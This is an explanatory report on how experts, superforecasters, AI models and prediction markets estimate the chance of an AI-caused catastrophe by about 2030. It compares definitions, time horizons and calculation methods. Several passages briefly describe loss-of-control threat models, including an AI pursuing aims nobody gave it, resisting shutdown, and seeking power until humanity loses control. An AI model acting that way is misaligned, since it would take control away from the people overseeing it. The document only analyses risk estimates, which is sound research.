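# The chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within a few years: how it is estimated, and why a small number can be alarming

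## What does a probability of AI catastrophe by a set date say?

A forecast of AI catastrophe is an estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause mass death, or the end of humanity, by a stated year such as 2030 or 2036. These forecasts come from AI researchers, staff at AI companies, and superforecasters, who are generalists with top accuracy records in short-range forecasting tournaments. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no past rate to work from and every figure is a judgement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates from effectively zero to 99%. The estimates vary partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they are answering different questions.

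In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems act as their makers intend, wrote that AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A few months earlier, a panel of AI experts gave a median estimate of 1% for the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2030 if AI progress is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

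These estimates differ in the event, the date and the assumptions, so comparing them doesn't directly show who is more worried. Hubinger's was for the death of everyone by about September 2036, with no assumption about how AI develops. The panel's was for a global catastrophe by 2030, in a hypothetical world where AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Here and in the rest of this report, "global catastrophe" means the death, within five years, of more than one in ten of the people alive at the start of that period.

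To compare two such probabilities, a reader needs to know the event each one refers to, the cause of that event, the horizon (the date by which the event must happen to count), and the conditions the forecaster assumed.

### The event

Forecasters use at least four thresholds of harm, two of which appear in the institute's 2026 survey. A third comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. The fourth, extinction, comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 forecasters gave probabilities for several kinds of disaster. Hadshar and the institute wrote up the tournament's results on AI.

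| Threshold | Forecasts that use it | Can money alone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | 2026 expert panel | Yes |
| More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial loss | Saeri and colleagues | Yes |
| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2026 expert panel; 2022 tournament | No |
| Extinction, counted as a population below 5,000 | 2022 tournament | No |

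The dollar figure is the same in the top two rows, although the death tolls differ by a factor of 20,000. A cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody would meet both thresholds. Saeri and colleagues also accept "civilizational-scale" intangible harm, such as a global collapse of democracy. They concede that their anchors may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different harms in mind. Their experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but such an outcome need not involve a million deaths.

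Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog essay on the 2022 results, doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe on this scale. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades. Extinction is a much higher threshold. The superforecasters of 2022 gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction, so changing the threshold alone changed the estimate more than fivefold.

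Definitions of catastrophe vary. The review *Extinction of the human species* mentions a proposal to count an event as a global catastrophe if it causes at least 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Many writers prefer the term "existential catastrophe", which includes some futures in which people survive. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* distinguishes four broad approaches to defining it, only one of which centers on extinction. Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute explained in a forum post (as Jhrosenberg) that one of the institute's studies counted extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years.

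### The cause

AI could contribute to mass death in several ways. Someone may use it to build a weapon (misuse). A system that runs critical infrastructure may fail (accident). A system may pursue aims that nobody gave it and resist attempts to shut it down (loss of control). Or governments may fight a war that AI made more likely or more deadly. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not say which of these he meant.

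These causes overlap, and so do the survey categories built on them. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm that could come equally from misuse, misaligned systems or accident. Their experts gave each about a 21% chance of reaching the catastrophic level. Harm from an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so adding the two percentages would count it twice.

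A forecaster also needs a rule for when to count deaths as caused by AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule from the 2022 tournament. AI must be the direct or proximate cause, which includes events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" its substantial involvement in the year before. Under this rule, a nuclear war that starts with an AI system's false alarm would count, but a war that two states would have fought anyway would not, even if AI helped plan the logistics. Many cases are less clear, and forecasters classify them differently. Some on the 2026 panel argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two people with the same expectations about the world could therefore give different probabilities for a catastrophe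 "caused by AI".

### The horizon and the conditions

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger's "within the next decade" covers ten years, while Coxon's phrase covers a little over four.

A forecast with a set end date, or horizon, gives the cumulative probability that the event happens at any time between now and then. This probability can only grow as the date moves later, but forecasters disagree about how fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks on each other's arguments. By the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and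 0.12% among the sceptics. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including major declines in population and very low well-being, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics spread their probability over the centuries rather than concentrating it before 2100, as the worried group did. Because the second question changed the event as well as the horizon, the comparison cannot show how much of the convergence comes from the longer horizon alone.

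The panel's 1% is a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes something else is true, in this case rapid AI progress. For a world of slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the same experts' median was 0.08%. An unconditional forecast averages such figures, weighting each by the chance of its condition. Suppose only these two worlds were possible and a forecaster gave the rapid one a 20% chance. The unconditional probability of a global catastrophe by 2030 would then be 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.08%, or about 0.26%. Quoting the 1% without its condition would overstate this forecaster's risk nearly fourfold.

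The same arithmetic can reveal beliefs that a forecaster has not stated. Some of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also answered a survey after it ended. During the tournament, this group's median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. In the survey, it was 1% if artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour) arrives by 2070. Someone who held both beliefs could give such AI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by then. The check is rough, because these are group medians and the two questions defined extinction a little differently, but it suggests that the superforecasters' estimates of extinction were low largely because they doubted such AI would arrive by 2070.

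Some estimates are conditional on what people do. Saeri and colleagues asked for one set of answers assuming that organisations carry on as before and another assuming that they take pragmatic precautions. With precautions, the number of risks above the 10% mark fell from 18 to five. Other conditional statements include no number. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) if people build it "without more robust alignment", and that most people could then die. He did not say in that statement how likely people are to build it that way.

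### Why p(doom) does not compare

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, and people often give it without a date or a definition. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for estimating its probability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", without specifying an event or a year. Formal survey questions can also omit a date, as did one about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

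The probability of an AI catastrophe rises as the time horizon lengthens and falls as the threshold gets more severe, so an undated figure supports only some inferences. If someone gives a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction at any time in the future, their chance of extinction by 2030 can be at most 20%. Their chance of a global catastrophe at some time must be at least 20%, provided that extinction would come through mass death and not a slow fall in births. Nothing follows about the chance of a global catastrophe by 2030, because the earlier date lowers the probability and the less severe threshold raises it. If the 20% is for "doom", and that also covers futures in which people live on without power over their affairs, it still caps the chance of extinction by 2030 but no longer sets a minimum for the chance of a global catastrophe.

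The same person can give very different probabilities for near and distant dates. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a forum post, suggested that quite a few people expect current language models to fall short of general intelligence, but also expect general intelligence to be hard to control once it arrives. Such people would give a high figure for 2100 and a low one for 2030. A p(doom) with no date leaves out this difference. It also leaves out how outcomes differ, since *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes scenarios that have the same p(doom) but lead to different economic growth and human welfare.

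### A degree of belief

A 1% chance of extinction expresses a degree of belief. Someone who gives that estimate is as confident that extinction will happen as they would be of drawing the only black ball from an urn of a hundred. The estimate cannot mean that one case in every hundred ends in extinction, because extinction can happen at most once. Saeri and colleagues similarly describe their results as a summary of expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

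A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Nobody can test this on extinction, so evidence of a forecaster's calibration has to come from other questions.

If no disaster has happened by 2031, that will not refute a forecast of 1%, and it will barely count against a forecast of 10%. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, still thinks such numbers are useful. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he argued that policy debates already assume the risks are large enough to matter, usually without anyone giving a number to start from. A written probability lets others see how far their own estimates differ from it.

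### From cumulative probability to annual hazard

Forecasts with different horizons become easier to compare as yearly rates. The annual hazard, h, is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row, with the same hazard in each, is (1 − h)^T. The cumulative probability P is whatever remains:

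P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Solving the formula for the annual risk gives h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) uses this version to convert the 2022 tournament's forecasts for 2100 into annual risks.

The expert panel answered in mid-2026, about 4.5 years before the end of 2030, so its 1% corresponds to a hazard of about 0.22% a year. Hubinger's 10%, taken as exactly 10% over ten years, comes to about 1.05% a year. Dividing the probability by the number of years gives nearly the same results here, but it is less accurate for larger figures. A 50% chance over ten years is a hazard of 6.7% a year, while division would give 5%. Hubinger's post was published about 4.3 years before the end of 2030, and at a constant 1.05% a year the chance of extinction in that period would be about 4.4%. That is more than four times the panel's figure, which was for a far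 less severe event.

The comparison holds only if the hazard is constant, which is a poor assumption for AI. A constant hazard suits a danger whose source stays the same from year to year. If the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet, the hazard is close to zero until they exist. It may then jump, and later fall if people learn to control them. Hubinger's view fits this pattern. GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models "low" but said he was worried that the technology might soon develop and improve itself to the point where it threatened humanity.

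The 2026 panel's medians show a similar pattern. In the slow-progress world, they were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, which implies a yearly hazard of about 0.02% up to 2030 and more than twice that over the next twenty years. In the rapid world, where very capable AI exists by 2030, the medians were 1%, 5% and 10%, which implies a hazard of about 0.2% a year up to 2050 and half that afterwards. A group's medians convert only roughly into yearly hazards, but the hazard rises only in the world where powerful systems are still to come.

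The share of Hubinger's 10% that falls before 2031 could therefore be anything from almost none to nearly all. For example, a 1% chance of extinction by the end of 2030, followed by about 1.7% a year until September 2036, also gives 10% for the decade.

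## What numbers have forecasters given for the next few years?

### The 2026 expert panel

The broadest recent set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in repeated waves. The panel includes AI experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Many in the public group were keen participants in earlier studies, and the institute reweights the group's answers to match the national population. The ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026 and dealt mainly with catastrophic risk.

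In this wave, the median probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% under the slow scenario and 1% under the rapid one. The panel also uses a moderate scenario, and each scenario describes the state of AI at the end of 2030. Even the slow one includes some progress. In its 2025 wording, autonomous systems in advanced factories already do precise, repetitive jobs such as handling wafers in chip plants.

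The institute describes the gap between the slow and rapid worlds as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 (1% against 5%) and 2100 (2% against 10%), but the gap for 2030 is more than twelvefold (0.08% against 1%). This is probably because a slow world has very little time to produce such a disaster before 2031, while the later dates allow decades. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes when the numbers are this low. If the slow-world median for 2030 had been 0.1% instead of 0.08%, the gap would have been tenfold.

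Most other forecasts do not assume a scenario, so a figure without one is more useful for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. These also hint at how likely the experts think rapid progress is. If the slow and rapid worlds were the only possibilities, and the rapid one had probability w, then

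0.08% × (1 − w) + 1% × w = 0.3%

which gives w ≈ 24%. The figures for 2050 give 25%. Both are rough, because medians do not average exactly and because the moderate scenario must take some of the weight.

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. The experts agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They were divided on whether a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

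The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for global catastrophe. It gives figures for all three groups for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62% and the median superforecaster put it at 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They thought less often of transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

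Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% chance that it happens gives about 15.5% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The superforecasters' answers give 17.5% and 35%.

These products are approximate, because multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the individual products. Suppose three forecasters give the event a 90%, 60% and 30% chance of happening by 2050, and a 10%, 50% and 25% chance, respectively, of happening early if it happens by then. The medians are 60% and 25%, which multiply to 15%. But the forecasters' own probabilities of an early event are 9%, 30% and 7.5%, with a median of 9%. Without the individual answers, nobody can tell whether 15.5% is too high or too low for the panel.

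### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts made by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports the median answer from four leading models, initially two from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and two from Anthropic (Opus 5 and Fable 5.1). Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale.

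On September 10, the models' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. Their median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2030 was 1.1%. The 0.47% is close to the human experts' 0.3%, but this is weak confirmation because models that search the web can find the experts' published forecasts.

If the risk in the first twelve months is 0.01%, as the models forecast, about 0.46% is left for the remaining 3.3 years to the end of 2030. That is a hazard of about 0.14% a year, fourteen times the first year's. Between 2031 and 2050, the hazard averages about 0.29% a year. The models therefore put most of the risk later, as the expert panel does in its slow scenario.

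The models' forecasts also rise with faster AI progress. The institute had each model predict what the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, would be in six months. The forecast for 2030 was 1.42 times as high when it assumed a score at the 75th percentile of the models' own predictions.

The models' answers for 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and the median can move quickly. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), written within weeks of the launch, gave the figure for 2050 as less than 5%.

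### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some in AI and others in dangers such as nuclear war. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers gave prizes for good written rationales. For questions about the distant future, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts.

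The superforecasters' median forecast was a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 and a 0.0001% chance, or one in a million, of extinction. The AI experts gave 0.35% and 0.02%, which are 35 and 200 times higher. The two groups also differed on how likely a catastrophe was to lead to extinction. The superforecasters' extinction figure was a hundredth of their catastrophe figure, while the experts' was about a seventeenth.

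The superforecasters' low numbers fit their expectations about the technology. They gave only a 1% chance that by 2030 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed considerably more about near-term developments in AI than about its risks. Medians also don't show how widely estimates varied within each group. In the first stage, the superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%.

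The most comparable forecasts from the two years are the AI experts' 0.35% in 2022 and the experts' 0.3% in 2026, neither of which assumes a particular scenario. The expert panel's 1% in 2026 is a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01% in 2022, but this doesn't show that the perceived risk grew that much, because the two figures come from different kinds of forecaster and the later one assumes rapid progress.

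Even these two figures do not show a clear trend. The 2022 forecast covered just over eight years and the 2026 forecast about four and a half, so the average annual hazard rose from about 0.04% to about 0.07%. Experts could have become more worried, but the rise could also have happened without any change in their views. If experts in 2022 thought nearly all the danger lay close to 2030, four years without a disaster would barely have changed their estimate.

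The tournament and LEAP also drew on different experts. Of the tournament's experts, 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Tournament participants also spent months debating their forecasts, while LEAP's members answer a series of surveys.

### Forecasts of a million deaths

Saeri and colleagues' late 2025 Delphi study produced much higher figures for almost the same period. Assuming no additional precautions, the experts gave dangerous capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* lists the next four risks as cyberattacks and weapons (21%), concentration of power (18%), an AI race (16.6%) and false information (12.8%). Saeri and colleagues found that all 24 risks stayed above 5% even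 with precautions.

The low threshold explains much of this. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A risk could reach the top level without any deaths, through intangible harm or a loss of more than $100 billion.

Losses from cybercrime could easily pass $100 billion over five years. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected this to reach $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even with slow AI progress. Interpolating between those years gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030, counting only losses reported to the FBI. AI would be responsible for only some of that. Still, an expert in the Delphi study who added up losses over five years could reach the catastrophic level without expecting anyone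 to die.

The five risks that stayed above 10% with precautions support the same conclusion. One is environmental harm and another is inequality and unemployment, and both could pass the threshold on cost alone.

The scale may also have affected the results. As the paper describes it, "severe" financial losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones begin above $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no matching level and may have rounded up. The paper also reports means, while the LEAP figures are medians, and a few very high answers can raise a mean without moving the median.

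A smaller survey shows how much the choice of average matters. In October 2024, members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI would directly cause more than a million deaths within a single year during the following decade. Financial damage did not count toward this threshold. The six forecasters who answered gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group took the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 9.7%, and published it as 10%. The median of the six answers is 13% and the ordinary mean is 17.3%.

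One member explained a high estimate by putting the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%, and the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrives and 20% if it does not. The overall chance of a million deaths is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%.

That calculation uses a broad category, which includes wars that states fight with AI. Under Samotsvety's rules, one event can count under several headings. For example, an AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. The 10% for AI therefore overlaps with the group's 23% for war.

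### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, and Manifold, where users bet on outcomes, host questions about AI disasters in the next few years. Their figures change constantly. Those given here are from early 2025, before the release of the most capable current models, so they are weak evidence of what users think now.

At that time, Metaculus users gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. They gave a 25% chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. Both questions cover only incidents in which an AI system behaves unexpectedly, so deliberate use of AI to kill would not count.

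Manifold's traders put the chance of AI causing at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030 at 32%, counting misuse and war. Two other Manifold markets, on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, stood at 13% and 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who thinks extinction very likely, created the one at 13%, and people who share his views may be more likely to find it and trade on it. His market also has different rules. It returns everyone's stakes in 2027, so its traders are betting on how the price will move before then.

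Some of the platform figures contradict one another. Manifold gave a 56% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people before 2029, but only 55% for one that kills at least 1,000. Any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the first probability cannot be higher. Each of these markets had fewer than 15 traders.

### Estimates by individuals

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for a clear event, the death of all humans, and has a date, a combination that is unusual among personal estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave a similar number without clearly defining the event or giving a date. Harford reports that Hinton called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

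In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic published a warning to his loved ones on X. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) gives his estimate as 50% by 2030 but doesn't define the event. A "risk to humanity" could mean extinction or something much milder, and the newspaper's summary mentions threats to survival, critical infrastructure and livelihoods.

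Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky called their 2025 book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional forecast with no date. To turn it into a probability for 2030, a reader would also need to estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligence by then.

Personal estimates can also change as other people repeat them. In its post introducing AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is a much more specific claim.

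### The figures side by side

The table orders the forecasts by the severity of the event, then by date. Figures for LEAP, AIRO and the tournament are medians. Each forecast runs to the end of the year given unless the entry includes "before" or a month.

| Event | Horizon | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | LEAP experts; superforecasters (2026) | About 15.5%; 17.5% (products of medians) |
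| Same | 2035 | LEAP experts; superforecasters (2026) | About 31%; 35% (products of medians) |
| Same | 2050 | LEAP experts; superforecasters; public (2026) | 62%; 70%; 35% |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion, from a malfunction | Before 2032 | Metaculus (early 2025) | 80% |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, from a malfunction | Before 2032 | Metaculus (early 2025) | 25% |
| 1 million deaths or $100 billion | Before 2030 | Manifold (early 2025) | 32% |
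| 1 million deaths, $100 billion or vast intangible harm | Late 2030 | Saeri and colleagues (late 2025) | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks; highest 21.5% (means) |
| 1 million deaths within one year | October 2034 | Samotsvety (2024) | 10% (geometric mean of odds) |
| Global catastrophe | September 2027 | AIRO models (2026) | 0.01% |
| Global catastrophe | 2030 | Tournament superforecasters; AI experts (2022) | 0.01%; 0.35% |
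| Global catastrophe | 2030 | LEAP experts (2026) | 0.08% if progress is slow; 0.3% with no scenario; 1% if rapid |
| Global catastrophe | 2030 | AIRO models (2026) | 0.47% |
| Extinction | Before 2030 | Two Manifold markets (early 2025) | 5%; 13% |
| Extinction | 2030 | Tournament superforecasters; AI experts (2022) | 0.0001%; 0.02% |
| Extinction | September 2036 | Hubinger (2026) | More than 10% |
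| "Risk to humanity", event unclear | 2030 | Jurkovic (2026) | 50% |

### Which differences are real disagreements?

Much of the spread in the table comes from the definitions. LEAP's experts gave about 15.5% for the smaller harm event by 2031 and 0.3% for a global catastrophe by 2030. These figures differ about fiftyfold because the threshold for a global catastrophe is so much higher. One person could consistently agree with the Delphi study's 21.5%, Samotsvety's 10% and LEAP's 0.3%, since a million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity.

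Definitions alone cannot explain other differences between forecasts. If one event is defined more strictly than another and has an earlier deadline, a consistent forecaster must give it a lower probability. When estimates from two sources break this rule, the sources disagree about the risk itself, or at least one of them is unreliable.

Hubinger gave a probability of more than 10% for the death of everyone by September 2036. The expert panel gave 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050. The panel's probability is less than a fifth of his, even though its event is much less severe and its deadline is fourteen years later. Assuming rapid AI progress raises the panel's figure only to 5%. Hubinger is therefore far more worried than the median expert, and different views of how fast AI will advance cannot fully explain the gap.

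The Manifold figures also differ from the panel's. Traders gave a 32% chance of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, about twice what the panel's answers imply for 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2031. The lower of the two extinction markets was at 5%, five times the panel's figure for a global catastrophe in a rapid world. These prices are weaker evidence of disagreement than Hubinger's statement, because the traders were betting play money more than a year before the panel answered, when less was known about how AI would develop.

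Disagreement is clearest among people who answered the same question at the same time. Samotsvety's six answers ranged from 1% to 40%, and the 2022 superforecasters' estimates of extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to more than 20%. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such numbers are not based on any validated model or method. Discussion does not necessarily narrow the gap. When the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project ended, its worried and sceptical groups were still far apart on the risk by 2100. All of the worried participants were experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

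## How is an estimate for the next few years built, and what should change it?

Most forecasters who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 do so by weighting scenarios, multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to a disaster, or starting from how often comparable events have happened. Many combine these methods, and few publish their calculations. The methods have different weaknesses, which partly explains why forecasters give different answers to the same question.

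### Weighting scenarios

This method averages the risks in several possible worlds, weighting each by its probability. The 2026 LEAP medians for a global catastrophe by 2030 can serve as an example: 1% if AI progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. A weight of 23% on rapid progress and 77% on slow progress gives

0.23 × 1% + 0.77 × 0.08% ≈ 0.29%

A weight of 50% on each gives 0.54%. The rapid scenario accounts for almost four-fifths of the first total, so the estimate depends mainly on the 1% and the weight given to rapid progress.

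The 23% comes from a 2025 LEAP question. Each panellist predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress, leaving 49% for a moderate scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the 23% as a probability and changed the wording after readers objected.

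An expected share of votes is different from the probability that the scenario will happen. A forecaster who was sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress would answer 23%, while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it. The forecaster could also answer 23% after seeing a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would.

The example also treats the moderate scenario as if it were slow. With weights of 28%, 49% and 23% on the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, the total risk is 0.40% if the risk in the moderate scenario is 0.3%, and 0.74% if the moderate scenario is as dangerous as the rapid one.

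A newer and more direct weight would be better, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of LEAP's eighth wave, which asked in April and May 2026 when rapid progress would arrive, does not give the answer. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does report forecasts for artificial general intelligence. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that this happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly 20% by 2039.

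The rapid scenario is harder to meet because it includes physical tasks and has a deadline nine years earlier. A forecaster who reads it literally and shares the panel's view of general intelligence should therefore give it a probability well under 20%. If the forecaster gives it 10% and assigns the rest to slow progress, the estimate falls to 0.17%.

The experts' estimate with no scenario specified, 0.3%, is consistent with different weights on rapid progress. It fits the 24% weight calculated earlier, but putting 10% on rapid progress, 50% on moderate progress with a 0.3% risk, and 40% on slow progress gives almost the same total, 0.28%.

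A weighted average can't exceed the highest figure in it, so even someone certain of rapid progress would get only 1% from the panel's figures. Anyone who estimates several percent for 2030 must therefore think rapid progress is more dangerous than the median expert does, and scenario weighting can't show who is right.

### Multiplying the steps

Forecasters can split a catastrophe scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, whose analysts broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities.

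The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this approach to AI in a 2022 report on systems that seek power. He estimated the probability of six steps happening by 2070, each assuming the earlier ones had happened: people can build AI that plans and acts strategically (65%), they have strong incentives to do so (80%), safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (40%), some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage (65%), their power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control (40%), and the result is an existential catastrophe (95%). These multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

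A similar calculation for a global catastrophe by the end of 2030 could have four steps. Suppose, only for illustration, that there is a 25% chance that capable enough systems exist in time, a 40% chance that such a system has harmful aims or that people use one to cause mass harm, a 20% chance that safeguards fail, and a 10% chance that more than a tenth of humanity then dies. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% chance of catastrophe.

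That product is correct only if each number takes the earlier steps into account. A common mistake is to estimate each step separately, as if the others had no bearing on it. Suppose that, once capable systems exist, the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with them:

| Step | Careful world | Careless world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful aims or misuse | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Safeguards fail | 4% | 36% | 20% |
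| More than a tenth of humanity dies | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| All three happen | 0.008% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

The chance that all three failures happen is 2.3%, not the 0.8% found by multiplying their averages, because the same carelessness makes each more likely and they tend to happen together. If harmful aims or misuse appear, the world is probably the careless one, and the chance that safeguards fail rises from 20% to 32%. If safeguards also fail, the chance of mass death is about 18%. Multiplying 2.3% by the 25% chance of capable systems gives a 0.57% chance of catastrophe, almost three times the first answer.

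Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks as one way to represent such links. In these diagrams of causes and effects, the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. They note that simpler models often miss these dependencies, for example in a cyberattack whose later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones do. The networks still need probability estimates, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones. Traditional risk assessment also assumes that engineers can list the ways a system may fail, which is more realistic for a reactor than for a general-purpose AI system that people use in open-ended ways.

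One step can also make a later one less likely. For example, a frightening new system might lead governments and developers to tighten safeguards. Treating the steps as independent would then make the estimate too high.

An estimate that leaves out some routes to catastrophe will be too low. Carlsmith's chain covers only AI that seeks power, so it doesn't include a terrorist group using AI to make a pathogen, or a nuclear war that begins with an AI system's false alarm. If three separate routes each had a 0.2% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the total would be about 0.6%, but an estimate that covered only one of them would give 0.2%.

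The estimate also depends on which steps the forecaster chooses. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 2023 project with 11 worried and 11 sceptical forecasters. The sceptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong, and the worried group replied that survival requires many things to go right. Five necessary failures with a 30% chance each give a 0.24% chance that all of them happen, while five necessary successes with a 90% chance each leave a 41% chance that at least one fails. Neither list is obviously wrong, so people can pick the one that supports the answer they already hold.

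### Reference classes

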